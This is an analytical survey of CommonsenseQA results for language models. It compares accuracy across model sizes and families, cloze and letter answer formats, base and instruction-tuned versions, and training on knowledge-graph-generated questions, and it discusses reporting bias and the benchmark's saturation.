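Gu and colleagues tested 40 base models with the same five solved examples. Some of the models come from the same family, so comparing their scores shows whether the pattern in GPT-2 and GPT-3 still holds. The cloze scores in the table use PMI.

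| Family | Weights | Format | Smaller model | Larger model | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1 and 6.7 billion | cloze | 50.9% | 62.1% | 4.1 |
| OLMo | 1 and 7 billion | cloze | 62.2% | 70.8% | 3.1 |
| Llama 2 | 7 and 13 billion | cloze | 74.2% | 74.0% | −0.2 |
| Llama 3 | 8 and 70 billion | cloze | 69.9% | 75.8% | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 | 8 and 70 billion | letters | 73.9% | 83.2% | 3.0 |

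As a rule of thumb, the small models gain three to four points of accuracy with each doubling in size. The two Llama families gain less than that in the cloze format, but Llama 3 gains about as much when it answers by letter.

The tie between the two Llama 2 models does not rule out a true gain of three points from the extra size. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3.7 to 3.3 points. The larger model was also clearly better at answering by letter (68.1% against 59.2%), and its average over ten question sets was five points higher.

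### Models of the same size

Size explains much less when the models come from different developers or different training runs. Seven of the models that Gu and colleagues tested have about one billion weights, and all seven did better in the cloze format than with letters:

| Model | Accuracy, cloze format with five examples |
|---|---|
| OLMo-1B-0724 | 42.4% |
| Pythia-1B | 50.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 59.6% |
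| TinyLlama-1.1B | 61.1% |
| OLMo-1B | 62.2% |
| Zamba2-1.2B | 70.1% |
| DCLM-1B | 71.3% |

OLMo-1B did as well as Pythia-6.7B, which got 62.1%. DCLM-1B, from the DataComp-LM project on selecting better web text, did as well as OLMo-7B. It scored 20 points higher than Pythia-1B. If doubling a model's size adds three to four points, getting the same gain from size alone would take a model 30 to 100 times larger.

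Accuracy also varies among models with about seven billion weights. In the cloze format, Pythia-6.7B got 62.1%, MPT-7B 70.9%, Falcon-7B 73.4%, Llama 2 7B 74.2% and DCLM-7B 77.0%. Gu and colleagues attribute such differences to better training data, better model designs and other improvements. The models differ in all of these, so the paper's table can't show how much each contributed.

OLMo-1B-0724 scores 20 points lower on CommonsenseQA than OLMo-1B, a model of the same size that Ai2 released a few months earlier. It also lost 15 points on ARC-Easy and 6 on Social IQa, but gained 2 on HellaSwag, 4 on WinoGrande and 16 on BoolQ. Gu and colleagues do not discuss the drop, but something in the new training text may have made the model worse at producing the short, oddly worded phrases that count as right answers in CommonsenseQA. This seems more likely than a loss of everyday knowledge, because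 the model got better at predicting everyday scenes in HellaSwag.

A model family can also do unusually well in one format. With letters and five examples, Qwen2-7B got 81.2%, against 73.9% for Llama 3 8B and 72.4% for Mistral 7B. Lee and colleagues found a larger difference without examples, where the base version of Qwen3-8B got about 86% with letters and Llama 3.1 8B got 70.8%. Qwen's developers may have chosen better training text, or text with more multiple-choice questions. Outsiders can't rule out that it included some CommonsenseQA questions. The letter scores alone are not suspicious, though, because the base version of Qwen3-14B scores 11 points higher with letters than in the cloze format, and Mistral-Small-24B scores 10 points higher. For OLMo-7B-0424, which very likely trained on CommonsenseQA questions, the gap between letters and PMI was 15 points, the largest in the comparison.

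The number of weights has also become a less exact measure of size, because a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token. OLMoE has about seven billion weights but uses about one billion at a time. It got 72.9%, 11 points more than OLMo-1B and 2 more than OLMo-7B. A plot of accuracy against size can use either the total number of weights or the number used per token, so readers need to know which one the author chose.

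### When the format hides a difference

Under the OLMES rule, which keeps the better of a model's cloze and letter scores, CommonsenseQA accuracy varies little among mid-range models. Of the 40 models that Gu and colleagues tested, 24 averaged between 65% and 80% over all ten question sets. On CommonsenseQA, 18 of these 24 scored between 70% and 76%.

Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B both fall in this range. Llama 3 8B leads by almost ten points across the ten datasets, but the two nearly tie on CommonsenseQA because the scoring rule compares Llama 3 8B's letter score with Llama 2 7B's cloze score. When both are scored by letter, Llama 3 8B leads there by 15 points.

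Results from Lee and colleagues suggest why the stretch is flat. These are base models with five solved examples, using the per-token score in the cloze format:

| Base model | Cloze | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 58.1% | 29.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.2% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.8% | 74.3% |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 72.1% | 75.4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 73.5% | 83.6% |

From 8 to 24 billion weights, the cloze score rose by 2.7 points and the letter score by 9.3. The cloze score seems to level off in the mid-seventies, even for Llama 3 70B, which scored at most 77.1% with any of the four scoring rules. Without the list of options, a model can't determine which of several sensible answers the question writer intended, and more knowledge doesn't help. The letter score starts near chance and overtakes the cloze score at about the point where the cloze score stops rising.

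A plot of accuracy against size should have one line for the cloze format and another for the letter format. Joining a small model's cloze score to a large model's letter score makes accuracy seem to rise slowly at middle sizes and then jump, a pattern neither format shows on its own. The cloze line is usually more informative for models with fewer than about three billion weights, and the letter line for models with more than about eight billion.

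### Base and instruction-tuned versions

Lee and colleagues tested the Llama and Mistral models before and after instruction tuning. Each cell gives the base version's accuracy, then the instruction-tuned version's.

| Model | Letters, no examples | Letters, five examples | Cloze, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.7% → 59.1% | 29.6% → 59.3% | 58.1% → 56.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.5% → 73.9% | 66.2% → 72.5% | 67.2% → 67.1% |
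| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 57.5% → 69.4% | 72.3% → 73.5% | 70.9% → 72.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.8% → 75.9% | 74.3% → 78.5% | 70.8% → 70.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 55.9% → 61.9% | 75.4% → 77.7% | 72.1% → 72.9% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 70.8% → 82.2% | 83.6% → 84.9% | 73.5% → 74.9% |

Instruction tuning added an average of 8.2 points when the model answered by letter without examples, but only 0.4 in the cloze format with five examples. It probably helped mainly by teaching the models to handle a list of lettered options. Solved examples can teach a base model much of the same thing, which is why the gains in the middle column are only one to six points for every model except the smallest.

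Instruction tuning may add everyday knowledge that the flat cloze scores don't show, because the cloze format is a crude test for the larger models. Lee and colleagues also used plain prompts without chat markers, which may have lowered the instruction-tuned models' scores.

Gu and colleagues found that prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning on MMLU raised the scores of instruction-tuned models such as Llama 3.1 8B, but tended to lower the scores of base models slightly.

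### How the score moves during training

In *Counting and Min-Cost Encoding for Tokenization in Large Language Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proposed a tokenizer that packs more text into each token, which makes a model faster to run. To check that it did no harm, they trained models with 1.8 and 8 billion weights from scratch and compared them with models of the same size that used Qwen's tokenizer. They tested all the models on 11 question sets, including CommonsenseQA, after the main phase of training and again after the final phase. The CommonsenseQA scores come from the cloze format without examples.

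| Model | After the main phase | After the final phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion weights, Qwen's tokenizer | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| 1.8 billion weights, new tokenizer | 38.7% | 36.1% |
| 8 billion weights, Qwen's tokenizer | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| 8 billion weights, new tokenizer | 41.6% | 42.9% |

During the final phase of training, the two models with Qwen's tokenizer each improved on all 11 question sets except CommonsenseQA. Size also made little difference on CommonsenseQA, where the larger model beat the smaller one by 2.9 points, compared with 21 points on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions.

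The cloze format without examples hides most of the difference between models, so similar scores are expected. They are not evidence that the larger model had learned little more about everyday life. With five examples in the prompt, the same comparison would probably have shown a clear gap.

These numbers are also not a sound basis for ranking the tokenizers. If the test used the usual 1,221 questions, the 2.4-point difference between the two smaller models after the final phase could easily be due to chance. The tokenizers can also split the same answer into different numbers of tokens, since the new one can store a common phrase of several words as a single token. This would matter if the scoring rule divides by the number of tokens. Shi and colleagues compare the tokenizers by their averages over all 11 sets, which are nearly equal.

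### Training on questions made from knowledge graphs

Some published "zero-shot" scores come from models that practised on hundreds of thousands of multiple-choice questions first. Ma, Ilievski and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge-driven Data Construction for Zero-shot Evaluation in Commonsense Question Answering*, had a program write such questions from knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts such as ConceptNet. It works in three steps:

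1. The program turns a triple into a sentence with a template, such as "losing weight is for being healthier".
2. It cuts off the end of the sentence. "Losing weight is for" becomes the question and "being healthier" the right answer.
3. It takes two distractors from other triples with the same relation, here "embedded software" and "buying things in store". It rejects a distractor if the graph also links it to "losing weight" by that relation.

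One set of 535,000 training questions came from ATOMIC, a graph about events and how people react to them. Another set of 157,000 came from ConceptNet, WordNet (a database of word meanings) and Wikidata. Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large to score the right answer above each wrong one by a fixed margin. For a question with *m* options, the quantity that training reduces is

loss = (1 ÷ *m*) × the sum, over the wrong options, of max(0, *η* − *s*(right) + *s*(wrong))

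where *s* is the average log-probability of the words in the question with that option filled in, and *η* is the margin. Suppose that the margin is 1, the right answer scores −2.5, and the wrong ones score −3.0 and −4.0. The first wrong option is only 0.5 below the right one, so it adds 0.5 to the sum. The second is 1.5 below, so it adds nothing, and training leaves it alone.

Ma and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on the same material rewritten as plain sentences, with the right answers filled in and no wrong answers to compare. This was meant to separate the effect of learning the facts from that of practice in choosing between answers.

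| Extra training for RoBERTa-large | Accuracy on CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|
| None | 45.0% |
| ATOMIC, plain sentences | 43.8% |
| ATOMIC, questions | 64.2% |
| ConceptNet, WordNet and Wikidata, plain sentences | 57.3% |
| ConceptNet, WordNet and Wikidata, questions | 67.9% |
| Questions from all the graphs | 67.4% |
| CommonsenseQA's own training questions | 78.5% |

Training RoBERTa on ATOMIC facts written as sentences did not improve its accuracy, but training it on the same facts written as questions raised accuracy by 19 points. Most of that gain must come from learning how to choose between options. Sentences from ConceptNet and the sources grouped with it did raise accuracy, by 12 points, but the reason is less clear. CommonsenseQA's answers are mostly ConceptNet entries, so the sentences may have taught RoBERTa the facts or only made the answers' unusual wording more familiar.

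The generated training questions may have contained the facts behind the CommonsenseQA test questions. Ma and colleagues excluded the ATOMIC facts behind the Social IQa test questions from training, but describe no such step for ConceptNet and CommonsenseQA. They kept 95% of the generated questions for training, to cover as much knowledge as possible.

RoBERTa's score of 67.4% is called zero-shot because the model never trained on CommonsenseQA's own questions. It isn't zero-shot in the stricter sense of having no training on the task, because RoBERTa had trained on nearly 700,000 other multiple-choice questions. The largest GPT-3 scored 66.7% without any such training, so the two scores are not directly comparable. The same training helped GPT-2 much less than RoBERTa, raising GPT-2 Large only from 41.4% to 48.6%.

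The program's questions had flaws. When Ma and colleagues had people answer 100 of them, the people got 78.0% right on those from ATOMIC and 80.7% on the others. A missing link in a graph can turn a true answer into a distractor. For "A person can", for example, raters could accept all three options: "cost several thousand dollars", "expressing boredom" and "check snow level". RoBERTa's accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 67.9% to 60.9% when the program made the distractors harder by choosing ones that resembled the question.

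In *Multi-hop Commonsense Knowledge Injection Framework for Zero-Shot Commonsense Question Answering*, Guan, Cao and colleagues (2023) built questions from two linked triples. For example, a revolving door is found at a bank, and a bank has to do with security. A question combining both facts has the answer "bank", and the distractors are other places that have a revolving door but no link to security. Adding such questions to those of Ma and colleagues raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy to 71.0%.

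Talmor and colleagues built CommonsenseQA in a similar way, so the practice questions resemble the test questions in both form and source. Guan and colleagues' method beat the best earlier method by 2.8 points on CommonsenseQA and 5.3 points on a question set about time, but by at most 0.2 points on the other three sets they tried.

### Facts that people seldom write down

A common argument is that language models can't learn everyday knowledge well because people don't write it down. English speakers write about black sheep far more than white ones, though most sheep are white. Researchers call this mismatch between the world and what people write about it reporting bias. Holtzman and colleagues say it limits any score based on probability, since a model learns what people are likely to write on websites that are easy to collect.

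Reporting bias could cause errors in two ways. A fact may be missing from the training text, or it may be there but look less probable than something more newsworthy. PMI can correct some errors of the second kind, since it adjusts for how common an answer is in general, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned.

Accuracy kept rising as models were trained on more ordinary text, whereas it should have stalled if missing facts set a low ceiling. The best of the 40 base models that Gu and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-72B, got 89.7%, about the same as the human majority vote of 88.9%. Among models with about one billion weights, differences in training alone changed accuracy by 20 points or more. Qwen3-14B cannot have lacked the facts either, since a single solved example more than doubled its cloze score.

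The best opposing evidence is that RoBERTa gained 12 points from plain sentences made from ConceptNet, a collection of common knowledge written partly by volunteers, and related sources. But RoBERTa is small by current standards, and the gain may come from familiarity with ConceptNet's phrases.

A better test would sort the CommonsenseQA questions by how often a model's training text states the fact each one requires. If reporting bias limits recall, models should do worse on questions about rarely stated facts, and their accuracy on those questions should rise more slowly with model size than their accuracy on the rest. This test is feasible for a model with public training data, such as OLMo. On the present evidence, reporting bias may well slow learning in small models, but it doesn't stop large ones from answering most of the questions.

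### Everyday knowledge in other languages

CommonsenseQA is in English, the language with the most text on the web, so its scores are weak evidence of how models do in other languages. *Global PIQA* (2025) tests physical common sense in more than 100 languages, with questions that local researchers wrote by hand. Each question has two options, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The strongest models did well overall, but their accuracy was up to 37 percentage points lower in languages with little text.

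More than half of the questions in one part of the set refer to local foods, customs or other parts of a particular culture. A model can fail on them because it reads the language poorly or because the web has little about the place, and a reader can't tell which from a low score. A translated version of CommonsenseQA would not test for the second problem, because its questions describe a mostly American life of corner shops, dime stores and gym socks.

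### Where the strongest models stand

The leading models have had little room to improve on CommonsenseQA since 2024. In tests by Sprague and colleagues, GPT-4o and Qwen 2 72B both scored 87.3%. Qwen2.5-72B scored a similar 89.7%, but this is a letter score with five examples, so it isn't strictly comparable.

Scores near 90% are hard to interpret because the answer key is unreliable. If about a fifth of the questions are faulty, as Molfese and colleagues found, a model that answered every sound question correctly and agreed with the key on half of the faulty ones would score about 90%. A stronger model could score higher only by guessing what the question writer meant or by having seen the questions. Small leads may also be due to chance. If two models score near 90% and only their totals are known, they have to differ by about 2.4 points before the difference is unlikely to be luck.

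CommonsenseQA is therefore no longer much use for ranking the strongest models. It still separates small base models well, with scores ranging from 42% to 71% at one billion weights, and it takes little compute to run. Recent papers use it mostly for such purposes. Shi and colleagues used it to check a tokenizer, Lee and colleagues to compare prompt formats, and Gu and colleagues to help developers follow a base model through training.

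Easy questions can still expose weaknesses in strong models if the models have to answer correctly more than once. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues collected questions that are easy for people, and the top models answered 96 to 98% of them correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on every repeated try and close variant of a question, the average fell to 86%. Most of the wrong answers came from misreading images. CommonsenseQA has no images, so these figures don't carry over to it.

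A tester can ask a model each CommonsenseQA question five times, rotating the answer options by one position each time, and count the question as correct only if the model gets it right every time. This stricter count may show a difference between two models that both score 88% on a single run.
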